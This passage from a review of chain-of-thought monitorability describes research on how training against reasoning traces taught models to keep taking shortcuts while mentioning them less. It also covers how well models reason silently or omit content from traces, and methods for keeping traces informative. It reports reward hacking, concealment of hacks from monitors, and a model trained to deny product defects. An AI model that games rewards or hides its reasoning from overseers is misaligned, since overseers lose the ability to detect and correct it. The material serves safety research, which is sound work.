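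That late jump may mean that the model reached its decision only then, or that it had written the decision down and the probe picked it up from the text. *Why2Speak* therefore warns that a probe's agreement with a finished explanation is poor evidence that the stated reason existed before the model wrote it.

Probes can also find information that the trace leaves out. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), probes used the model's activity at the end of traces that may not mention a hint to identify which option the hint had pointed to, with over 86% accuracy. They did so even when the model had chosen a different answer. The hint was still in the prompt, so detecting it in the model's activity doesn't show that the model acted on it.

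## Gemini 4 Argon: an accidental penalty on written reasoning

In October 2026, alongside its safety assessment of a new model called Gemini 4 Argon, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning trace as well. The model mentioned shortcuts less often in its traces but did not stop taking them. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

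Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). They come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they are evidence about the penalty and not about how Gemini 4 Argon behaves. During training, solution features that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common and hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent (both relative changes). Google also found that the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% at the end. These percentages are shares of the reward hacks, not of all the model's attempts.

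It is tempting to read the 61% as the fall in the number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed, but that reading fits badly with the other figures. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start | End, if shortcuts rose by 26% | End, if mentioned shortcuts fell by 61% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 89 | 80 | 35 |
| Unmentioned | 11 | 46 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 126 | 54 |

If shortcuts rose in line with the suspicious features, the number that the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. That number could have fallen by 61% only if the model took about half as many shortcuts as before, even though the features associated with them became more common. The 61% fall was therefore probably in the use of terms for shortcuts, not in the number of shortcuts mentioned. A trace can use several of these terms for one shortcut, or use them while considering and rejecting one. Unmentioned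 shortcuts increased on either reading, but the increase could be anywhere from less than twofold to fourfold.

Google compared this run with a similar one "after thought visibility was removed", which suggests that whatever assigned the penalty had been reading the trace. In the second run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that the second model kept disclosing the same share of its shortcuts, because that share would shrink if the model took more shortcuts while the number of mentions stayed constant.

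### Two ways to avoid a penalty

A simple scoring rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses half a point if its trace mentions a shortcut. A genuine solution earns 1 point, a shortcut that the trace mentions earns 0.5, and a shortcut that it doesn't mention earns 1. The model can avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly or by leaving the shortcut out of the trace. If it can't solve the problem properly, it can earn the full point only by taking the shortcut and not mentioning it.

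An overseer who counts shortcuts by reading traces can't tell whether a model is taking fewer shortcuts or only mentioning fewer of them. Suppose a model takes 40 shortcuts in 100 attempts and mentions 36 of them, and after training the overseer finds only 14 mentions. The model may now take 16 shortcuts and mention nearly all of them, or it may still take 40 and mention about a third. To find out which, the overseer needs evidence from outside the trace, such as hidden tests or the features of solutions that Google measured.

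Rewarding correct steps is different, because the written steps are the work itself. If a labeller marks down "12 × 15 = 170" and the model learns to write 180, the solution is better and the labeller can see the improvement. A sentence such as "I'll just return the two expected outputs" is evidence about a program, and deleting it doesn't improve the program. The distinction isn't always clear, since a process reward model (PRM) for programming might mark down a plan to cheat as a bad step, which would create the same incentive as Google's accident.

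### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Other developers have made similar mistakes. OpenAI built a system to detect them, scanned its past reinforcement learning runs, and found that some of the language models it used as graders could read the traces of the models in training. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts in the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic exposed the traces of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, written before OpenAI's disclosure, had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem.

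These percentages measure how often a grader could see a trace, not how much the trace changed the score. OpenAI found no easily measured difference between scores from graders with and without access to the trace. A separate measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*, of how much a monitor can learn from traces, also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Google's penalty was aimed at shortcuts, so it would have fallen on the sentences an overseer most wants to read. For that reason, it is not surprising that Google saw a large effect and OpenAI saw none.

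Redwood Research thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise have raised. The remaining concern was about rare but important remarks. Suppose the trace refers to a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. Training might then remove such remarks without changing the average monitorability score. Redwood put the chance that something like this had happened at perhaps 3%.

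Redwood also argued that even a tiny fraction of a commercial training run may exceed the training in almost all published experiments on how quickly traces become less informative. Its example overstates the fraction tenfold, since 1.5% × 0.1% is 0.0015% of attempts, not 0.015%. But if the run covered ten trillion tokens, Redwood's rough guess, 0.0015% would still be 150 million tokens. OpenAI ran its own experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any of the released models had, and found little change in the properties it examined, such as how confident the trace sounds. Those properties may not change at the same rate as rare remarks about goals, however.

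### Leaving traces alone, and the cost

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons for expecting traces to be informative when nobody penalises their content. Developers train the final answer to be helpful and harmless, but an unscored trace doesn't have to look acceptable. Training also favours written thinking that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the trace should contain some of the thinking behind that answer. The second reason applies less to shortcuts that need no working. For example, Jia and colleagues' code-repair models left lookup tables out of their traces, even though nobody penalised those traces.

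Practical evidence also supports the policy. In 2025, OpenAI described a monitor that read the traces and actions of coding agents and very successfully flagged attempts to subvert the tests. The developers noticed both of the reward hacks that the agent found during training, each of which worked in nearly all of its environments. A developer who knows about a hack can repair the environment, which removes the reward for the behaviour itself. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that monitors that read traces did better in practical settings than those that saw only actions.

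The drawback of never training on the reasoning is that bad reasoning goes uncorrected. If a trace contains a plan to fit the visible tests and the resulting program passes them, training reinforces the plan along with the program. An overseer who has read the plan must then fix the tests or find some other way to penalise the program, which may be impossible where nobody can check the output reliably. A developer might also want a model to reason well in situations too rare or too dangerous to test, and the policy makes that harder. The policy in effect treats the trace like a held-out test set, which is useful for finding faults only as long as nobody trains on it.

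### Rewards on the output can also change the trace

Training can make traces less informative even when the grader sees only the outputs. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking traces too. Because the output depends on the trace before it, a safe-looking trace can also make a safe-looking output more likely. The reward for that output then reinforces the trace. The paper's two countermeasures improved the balance between informative traces and task performance.

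A flawed reward can have this effect even if nothing in it concerns safety. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In another task, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but a trivial statement earned the reward if it compiled. When models were trained with only the task reward, their traces in both tasks came to read like genuine reasoning, often with correct intermediate steps, while their outputs exploited the loophole. A monitor that read the traces became much less accurate.

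The traces remained easy to read. A language-model judge gave the Lean traces 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but only 1.0 for coverage, which measures how fully they contain the reasoning needed to reach the output. These experiments show that the effect is possible but not that it is usual, because the researchers chose hard mathematics problems and used the model's instructions to hint at the loophole, to encourage the model to find it.

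*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports the opposite effect, in which reinforcement learning on checkable answers made traces more informative to a monitor. It attributes much of the gain to the model reasoning in narrower, more predictable patterns. The gain was negligible after training on excessively hard tasks, and allowing longer responses in training could reduce it even when performance improved. Answer tokens also often attended less to the trace when the trace was more monitorable. Attention is only a rough guide to what a network uses, but this finding is a reason not to assume that answers depend more on traces that are easier to monitor.

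Both results may be right. Writing out the solution can help the model earn the reward when a task has no easy loophole. But if a negative number always earns full marks, the working doesn't help, and training doesn't push the model to keep it consistent with the answer. Avoiding penalties on traces may therefore not be enough to keep them informative. One option is to keep the same reward but change how training adjusts the network, as Jia and colleagues did. Another is to reward traces for being informative.

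### Rewarding a trace for predicting the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried the second option. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the output, they train the model to increase

I(A;C|P) = H(A|P) − H(A|P,C)

This is how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt. Completeness, the property Jia and colleagues defined, depends instead on how much the prompt adds for someone who already has the trace.

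To estimate this quantity, the model makes *n* attempts at the same prompt. The training program then checks how probable each output is after its own trace and after the traces from the other attempts. The reward for attempt *i* is

rᵢ = (1/Lᵢ) × [log p(aᵢ|P,cᵢ) − log((1/*n*) Σₖ p(aᵢ|P,cₖ))]

where aᵢ is the output, Lᵢ is its length in tokens, cᵢ is the trace that came before it, and the sum runs over all *n* traces. Suppose there are four attempts, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so before dividing by length the reward is log₂(0.8/0.3) ≈ 1.4 bits. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after every trace, the reward would be zero, because its own trace would reveal nothing specific about it.

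The method also gives the same reward to all attempts in the top quarter of each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces. A limit keeps the outputs that follow any given trace close to those of the original model. Without this limit, a model could raise the reward by giving its traces a meaning that outside readers would not understand. The objective does not depend on a monitor's verdict, labels for bad behaviour or success at the task.

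In one experiment, the starting point was a 7-billion-parameter model whose earlier training had rewarded it for passing visible tests and for traces that a monitor approved. It usually fitted its programs to the visible tests, and its traces usually described general solutions. Anwar and colleagues then trained it further with their objective and, for comparison, with a reward for simply writing longer traces:

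| Further training | Shortcuts | Genuine solutions | Shortcuts the monitor caught | False alarms | Average trace, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 |
| Information reward without the limit | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 |
| Reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 |

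Length doesn't explain the improvement. With the information reward and the limit, the share of attempts with a shortcut that the monitor missed fell from about 85% to about 17%. Most of that fall came from the model taking fewer shortcuts, since the monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of those that remained. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which the model behaves as before but its trace shows what it is doing, from "replacement", in which both the trace and the behaviour change. Most of the improvement here was replacement. The model learned to write traces that would have led even the original model to produce correct code, so these traces did affect the output.

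The objective also helped with a model that had learned, from documents about a fictional company, to deny product defects to customers. The model's denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and a monitor caught 93.1% of the denials that remained, compared with 39.5% of denials before. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors got better at predicting from unfinished traces whether the reply would be safe, even though the traces were shorter. In another test, earlier training had shortened the traces of GPT-OSS-120B and lowered their score for coverage and legibility on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new objective recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length, but a reward for length was competitive with it here.

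The evidence that the objective makes answers depend more on the reasoning is less convincing. Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer. In the model with shortened traces, the share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. On a set of ethical questions, the share also rose, but the traces became about twice as long and such passages became rarer within them.

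### Copied answers and missing causes

An obvious way to exploit this reward is to put the answer in the trace. Anwar and colleagues removed the copies they detected and found that monitorability hardly changed. In their earlier paper, they had told a model that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. They conclude that gaming was rare, because a judge found that the model intentionally tried to exploit the grader in only about 1% of attempts. But a model can repeat its answer without writing down why, so this figure may miss most of the gaming.

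Copying the answer into the trace adds no reward if every attempt reaches the same answer, because the other traces then predict it equally well. Likewise, if a model always takes the same shortcut and produces the same output, I(A;C|P) is zero whatever the traces contain, so the objective does not reward the model for mentioning the shortcut.

More information about the output also need not be the information an overseer wants. Let Y stand for whether a program takes a shortcut. The earlier paper proves that

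I(A;C|P) = I(Y;C|P) + I(A;C|Y,P)

The first term on the right is what the trace reveals about the shortcut, and the second is everything else it reveals about the program. A trace could raise the total by naming the variables and still give no sign that the program contains a table of expected outputs. In the experiments, the information estimate and the monitor's accuracy usually improved together, but the link between them was weak on the Lean task.

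Anwar and colleagues have not established whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts to circumvent them, and they expect both to matter more as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. The objective also rewards a trace only for predicting the model's output. If the output is a program, a trace that predicts it in enough detail may reveal that the program is hard-coded. But for a multiple-choice question, the trace only has to name the chosen option, so the reward gives the model no reason to mention a hint that influenced its choice.

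## Problems solved without written working

Keeping traces informative helps an overseer only if models have to write some of their reasoning down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models have to do this on hard enough problems. A model that can't finish a calculation in one pass through the network must use its trace as working memory. The intermediate results it writes down are part of the computation if it could not have reached the answer without them.

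The argument supports little more than the claim that hard problems require written working. The trace, which Levy and colleagues compare to a whiteboard, has to contain only what later passes need, and this may not be in a form that people can read. The argument also does not apply to problems that the network can solve in a single pass. METR found that models wrote out their working when they needed it to use a clue, which fits the argument well but has the same limit.

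### Serial depth

What a network can compute without written working depends partly on its serial depth, the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the result of the one before. Four people can add eight numbers in three rounds. Each adds a pair, then two of them add the four results, and one adds the last two. But if the task is to scramble a number a thousand times, each time starting from the previous result, extra people don't help, because nobody can start round 500 until someone has finished round 499.

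Each layer of a network can use only what earlier layers have computed. A network with 100 layers can do many computations in parallel, but it can do only 100 layers of work in sequence before it has to produce a token. If it first writes 50 tokens of working, each token is fed back in at the bottom layer, so the sequence of computation leading to the answer can run through 51 × 100 = 5,100 layers. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites a 2024 theoretical paper by Li and colleagues, which found that written steps let such networks solve inherently serial problems.

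"Hard enough" therefore depends on the network, and developers can change the threshold. Forkast, a trade news site, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) likewise cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it produces a token. With ten loops, the 100 layers in the example would allow 1,000 layer computations in sequence before the model wrote anything.

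### Measuring difficulty in human time

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by making a model answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can still solve. They express the difficulty as the time a skilled person would need.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes,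 compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier.

Both numbers are estimates of difficulty for people, not counts of serial steps. A student might spend half an hour looking for an idea that a model recognises at once from similar problems. But the same measure was used for all the models, so the jump is hard to dismiss.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers more kinds of task, with 37 test sets, 31 of which allow an answer of only one token. It fits a curve to the results:

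p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here p(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *s* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. For the earlier GPT-5.5, *h* was 3 minutes. For Astra, the single-token sets gave an *h* of 2.5 hours and an *s* of 0.28, so Astra should still solve about 35% of tasks that take a person 25 hours.

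The initial estimate of Astra's time horizon is hard to believe, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it begins to fail. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. One reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on such tasks, and thought the data supported only a figure "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The objection seems right, because the estimate rises above an hour with one imaginary set instead of ten. AISI's figures for mathematics are easier to interpret, though they cover only one subject.

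The scores on individual sets don't depend on the curve:

| Test, answered without a trace | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM1K) | 84% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Grid puzzles with an unstated rule (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Hash calculations | 4% | 20% |
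| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Many of the largest gains are on tasks that need serial reasoning, as one might expect from a deeper network. But the ability is very uneven across tasks. Only 16 of the sets gave a usable horizon of their own, and these ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for monitoring another AI's actions, with half under four minutes.

The first two rows also show that some of the earlier experiments are out of date. Uesato and colleagues paid people to mark the steps in grade-school solutions, and Astra now gets 97% of similar problems right without writing any steps. Young took many of his hinted questions from GPQA Diamond. A model as strong as Astra seldom needs a trace for such questions, so the working-memory argument gives little reason to trust the trace it writes.

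Progress has been faster than the same researchers expected. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, they had predicted from data up to April 2026 that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. OpenAI published Astra's system card, a safety report, in September 2026.

Meaningless text can also improve scores. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem, Astra's score rose from 77% to about 90%. But on a numerical test of strategic reasoning, adding just ten such numbers lowered the score by 14 points. Extra tokens let the network do more computation in parallel, although they don't increase the number of layers it computes in sequence. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found no benefit from adding rows of dots. For current models, an improvement that comes with a longer text is therefore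 not good evidence that the meaning of the words caused it.

### Better prediction, less need to write

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., November 2026) examines what drives these changes. It uses two proxies for how easily an overseer can monitor a model through its trace: how well the model reasons without a trace, and how well it can control what the trace says.

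Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model's perplexity fell. The base model is the network after pretraining, when it has learned only to predict text, and perplexity measures how badly it does so:

perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If three successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

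One likely reason that predicting text helps a model to reason silently is that people often write down a result without the working. A model that can do the working within a single pass will predict such text better. draganover argues that improvements in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, reliably increase unwritten reasoning, but describes the evidence as a strong correlation. Developers who lower perplexity usually change the size of the network or its training data too, so it is hard to tell which change matters. Wang and colleagues found that some changes to the architecture also improved unwritten reasoning.

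If the link is causal, it's awkward for developers, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. Traces could become less necessary even if no one penalises them, as Google accidentally did, or wants them to be less informative. OpenAI found a partial remedy in 2025. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one, and its trace is easier to monitor, but each answer takes more computation.

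### Control over what the trace says

In March 2026, models' control over their reasoning traces still looked like a minor concern. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to reason only in lowercase letters, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence. The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They had usually understood the instruction, and their traces often included remarks that they were failing to follow it, but they continued to fail.

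Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them increased control slightly. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut control by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI found these results reassuring but admitted that it did not know why control was low or whether it would stay low.

According to Forkast, Astra's system card gives scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. If both scores come from the March test or a similar one, the ceiling roughly quadrupled within six months.

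Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both *increase* control. The same kind of training had the opposite effect in the March result, but the small model had trained only on mathematics, where nothing rewarded it for obeying instructions about style. Reinforcement learning that rewards following instructions might well teach a model to follow them in its trace too, and so might imitating text from a model that already has this control. This is a guess, but it would explain the difference.

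These tests mostly concern form, such as writing in lowercase, which removes nothing an overseer needs. Leaving out a particular piece of reasoning might remove something important, and AISI tested this more directly by telling models to omit specified content. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up in traces tens of thousands of words long. The study gives no figures for how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such instructions. OpenAI's system card for Astra reports no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary, unrelated text.

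The two abilities matter more together than separately. A model that has to write down an intermediate result to reach the answer can't leave it out, however well it controls the wording of its trace. Once the network can work out that result within a pass, the model can omit it and still reach the answer. Neither ability shows that a model will do so, and Dhoot and Hao found that models usually wrote out the working for a hint even when they could have decoded it silently.

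### Reasoning in hidden states

Some researchers want models to reason without writing, because words are slow and may be a poor medium for reasoning. Normally, a model turns its final internal representation, a long list of numbers called a hidden state, into a single token and takes only that token as its next input. In hidden-state reasoning, also called latent reasoning, the model takes the hidden state itself as its next input. This adds serial depth, as writing does, but produces no text to read.

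A hidden state, the list of numbers a model computes at each step, can also carry far more information than a word. GPT-2, a small, old model that researchers often use for such experiments, chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 15.6 bits. Its hidden state has 768 numbers. If each held just one reliable bit, a single hidden step could pass on as much information as 49 tokens. That is an upper limit, and some of what a hidden state holds may be noise.

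Hidden steps bring back the choice between outcome and process supervision in an unfamiliar form. A developer can train on the final answer and leave the hidden steps to sort themselves out, or can tie each one to a step in a written solution. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compared the options by training GPT-2 on grade-school problems:

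| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no steps | 18.7% |
| Answers only, with hidden steps | 18.3% |
| Hidden steps that gradually replace written ones | 31.2% |
| The same, with each hidden step pulled towards an average of the written step's tokens | 23.2% |
| The same, with a decoder that must recover the written step | 39.1% |
| Written steps | 43.1% |

When the model was trained on answers alone, the hidden steps were useless because the training signal reached mainly the first one, and the later ones received too little to learn much. In the third row, the model started with written solutions and learned to replace the first step with a hidden one while still writing the rest, then to replace the first two, and so on. Each hidden step had to be good enough for the model to write what came next.

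The methods in the fourth and fifth rows also tie the hidden state directly to the written step. Forcing the hidden state to match the average of the step's tokens made the model worse. Averaging discards much of the step's meaning, including the order of the tokens. Training a second network, the decoder, to write out the step from the hidden state worked better. The best result used two hidden states per step. With one, accuracy was 34.9%.

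*Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links a model's hidden states loosely to written reasoning steps. Training compares hidden states and written tokens with a shared set of learned reference points, called prototypes, and encourages both to match the prototypes in similar ways. One hidden state can then cover parts of several written steps. With this method, GPT-2 averaged 50.0% on four sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 46.0% using written steps, and used less than half as many tokens.

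The advantage over written steps disappeared with larger models and harder problems. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 62.3% with hidden steps and 67.5% with written ones. On MATH, the competition problems that Lightman and colleagues used, it scored 11.0% with hidden steps and 21.0% with written ones, while Qwen3-4B scored 19.6% and 38.6%. Hidden-state reasoning of this kind is therefore not yet a serious alternative to written reasoning, though all of these models are far smaller than Astra.

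### What an overseer could read there

A decoder that turns hidden states back into written steps sounds like just what an overseer needs. Chen and colleagues tested how much such a decoder can recover. They froze their trained models and trained a new decoder to reconstruct each written step Sₜ from the matching hidden step Lₜ. The information that one contains about the other is

I(Lₜ;Sₜ) = H(Sₜ) − H(Sₜ|Lₜ)

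The decoder's average error, in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty about a step that remains once the hidden state is known. Subtracting that error from the step's total uncertainty therefore gives a minimum for the information the hidden state contains about the step. If a step has 12 bits of uncertainty and the decoder's error is 5 bits, the hidden state contains at least 7 bits about the step.

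Models with more recoverable steps also solved more problems. But in every model, the decoder did worse on later hidden steps than on earlier ones, so an overseer would see the steps nearest the answer least clearly. Chen and colleagues compared a handful of training methods on one small model, and some of those methods rewarded readability directly. They are therefore too optimistic in hoping that this kind of training will keep hidden reasoning open to audit because models that perform well will also be readable.

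A more basic difficulty is that the decoder learns what a correct written solution would contain at each point. It has no training that would help it describe a shortcut, so if the model took one, the decoder might print something garbled or a plausible step that the model never used. Even an accurate reconstruction shows only that the hidden state contains the information. To find out whether the answer depends on that information, someone would have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changed, as in the experiments that edit written traces.

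A hidden state may not correspond to a step of reasoning. Li and colleagues measured how similar the six hidden states were to each other in two earlier methods, CODI and SIM-CoT. In CODI, which did not supervise the hidden states directly, they fell into two alternating groups, with high similarity within each group and little between them. In SIM-CoT, which ties each hidden state to one written step, the last three were nearly identical. The written solution had fewer than six steps in 99% of the training examples, so the spare hidden states had nothing to represent. An overseer who counted six hidden states in either model would have learned very little about how many steps the reasoning took.

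### Checking an answer that has no working

Outcome supervision works much the same when a model writes no working. A program can check the answer just as easily, though memorised answers and lucky guesses still pass. An overseer can also still change the prompt and compare answers, as in the hint experiments.

Overseers have no steps to check when a model gives only an answer. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model (PRM) was useful because it located the first mistake in a solution, which it can't do with a bare answer of "12". The idea of a trace error doesn't apply either. An unwritten solution may well contain a wrong step that didn't affect the answer, but nobody can mark it.

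The overseer could ask the model to write out a solution after it answers, and check that. If every step is valid, the solution is good evidence that the answer is correct, however the model first reached it. But the model may have found the answer by a quite different method. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 in a different way from the one it described. A developer who trained the model on step labels for such solutions would be rewarding better explanations, and might not change how the model finds its answers.

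## Process supervision by design: separate modules and step-by-step approval

A developer can divide the work among separate modules and control what information passes between them, instead of relying on what one model writes about itself. A developer can also reward each action according to how an overseer judges it before it is taken, and ignore its results.

### A literature review in separate steps

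In a 2022 essay, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which built the AI research assistant Elicit, argued for systems made of steps that people understand and can supervise one at a time. People already trust some work on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. The approach should help most where results come too late to learn from, as with forecasts that run for decades.

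One of their examples is a literature review for someone who wants to know whether to take iron supplements:

1. Clarify the question, including the kind of iron and the hoped-for benefit.
2. Search for papers.
3. Judge each paper. Did it study the right question in similar people? Is it a randomised trial, or an analysis of such trials? Is its risk of bias acceptable?
4. Discard every paper that fails any of these tests.
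5. Combine the remaining papers into an answer or, if none are left, loosen the question and search again.

Separate modules could learn these steps from human demonstrations or from feedback on each step. Suppose the search finds 40 papers and five pass. If the module that writes the answer receives only those five, the text of the other 35 can't affect what it writes. An overseer can also reverse one verdict, rerun the last step and see how the answer changes. The list of accepted papers therefore controls which papers reach the answer, rather than only describing the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues made an exception for "strictly modular approaches" when they warned that written steps don't necessarily represent a model's reasoning. Here the developer restricts information by choosing what to put in each module's prompt, whereas Jia and colleagues' masks restrict it inside one network.

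Information can still get around the restriction. The last module might repeat the usual advice about iron that it learned in training, whatever the five papers found. A module's output can also carry more than its label suggests. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, but a written summary of a paper can convey an opinion through its tone. Each module is also as opaque as any other model. One that rejects a paper for "high risk of bias" may have responded to an obscure journal title, and any reasons it writes are another reasoning trace, which may not reflect the real cause.

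### Early modular systems and their accuracy

DeepMind researchers built systems of this kind later the same year. In the system described in *Selection-Inference* (2022), a model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion on a set of ten logic tasks. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) developed the design further. A selection model receives the question and a numbered list of statements, and picks some by number. An inference model receives only those statements, not the question, and writes what follows from them. A third model decides when the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question, then picks the answer option that best matches it.

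One question is what would reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The selection model picks the statements that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes and that airports have runways. The inference model concludes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. A second round combines this with the statement that more pathways mean less congestion, and the system answers "increasing the number of runways". The inference model can't work backwards from a favoured answer because it never receives the question.

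Creswell and Shanahan trained each model separately and never trained the whole system on its final answers. A fourth model scored individual steps, much like a process reward model (PRM), so that the system could search for a good chain of them. They tested the system on logic problems and on school science questions, with and without irrelevant statements in the list:

| System | Logic problems | Science | Science with irrelevant statements | Problems with invented facts (last set) |
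|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes the proof and the answer | 65.4% | 64.6% | 7.8% | 60% |
| One model writes the proof, another answers, with search | 85.4% | 82.9% | 76.2% | 40% |
| Separate selection, inference and answering, with search | 88.1% | 83.2% | 72.9% | 0% |

The last two rows differ in whether one model both selects statements and draws conclusions. Separating these jobs raised accuracy by 2.7 points on the logic problems but lowered it by 3.3 points on the hardest science set. Without the search, separation lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6.1 points on all three sets. But the separated system almost never invented facts, because the selection model could only choose from the list. Nothing guaranteed that each conclusion followed from the chosen statements.

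Creswell and Shanahan also removed the facts from the logic problems, leaving only the rules. The accuracy of the model that wrote both proof and answer fell by just 4.3 points, so it had hardly been using the facts. The modular system, here without search, answered "unknown" to 69.7% of the problems, as a careful reasoner should. It answered another 29.5% correctly, so nearly all the answers it did give were right. The rules must therefore still have contained some information about the answers. The selection model receives the question, so it may have picked rules whose conclusions matched the question.

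Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tried something similar with a general assistant from Anthropic. To find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model asks when each band formed. It answers each subquestion in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the original question, then combines the answers. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared this with an ordinary trace and with subquestions written and answered in a single conversation:

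| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a mistake in the reasoning | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions, one conversation | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions, separate conversations | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

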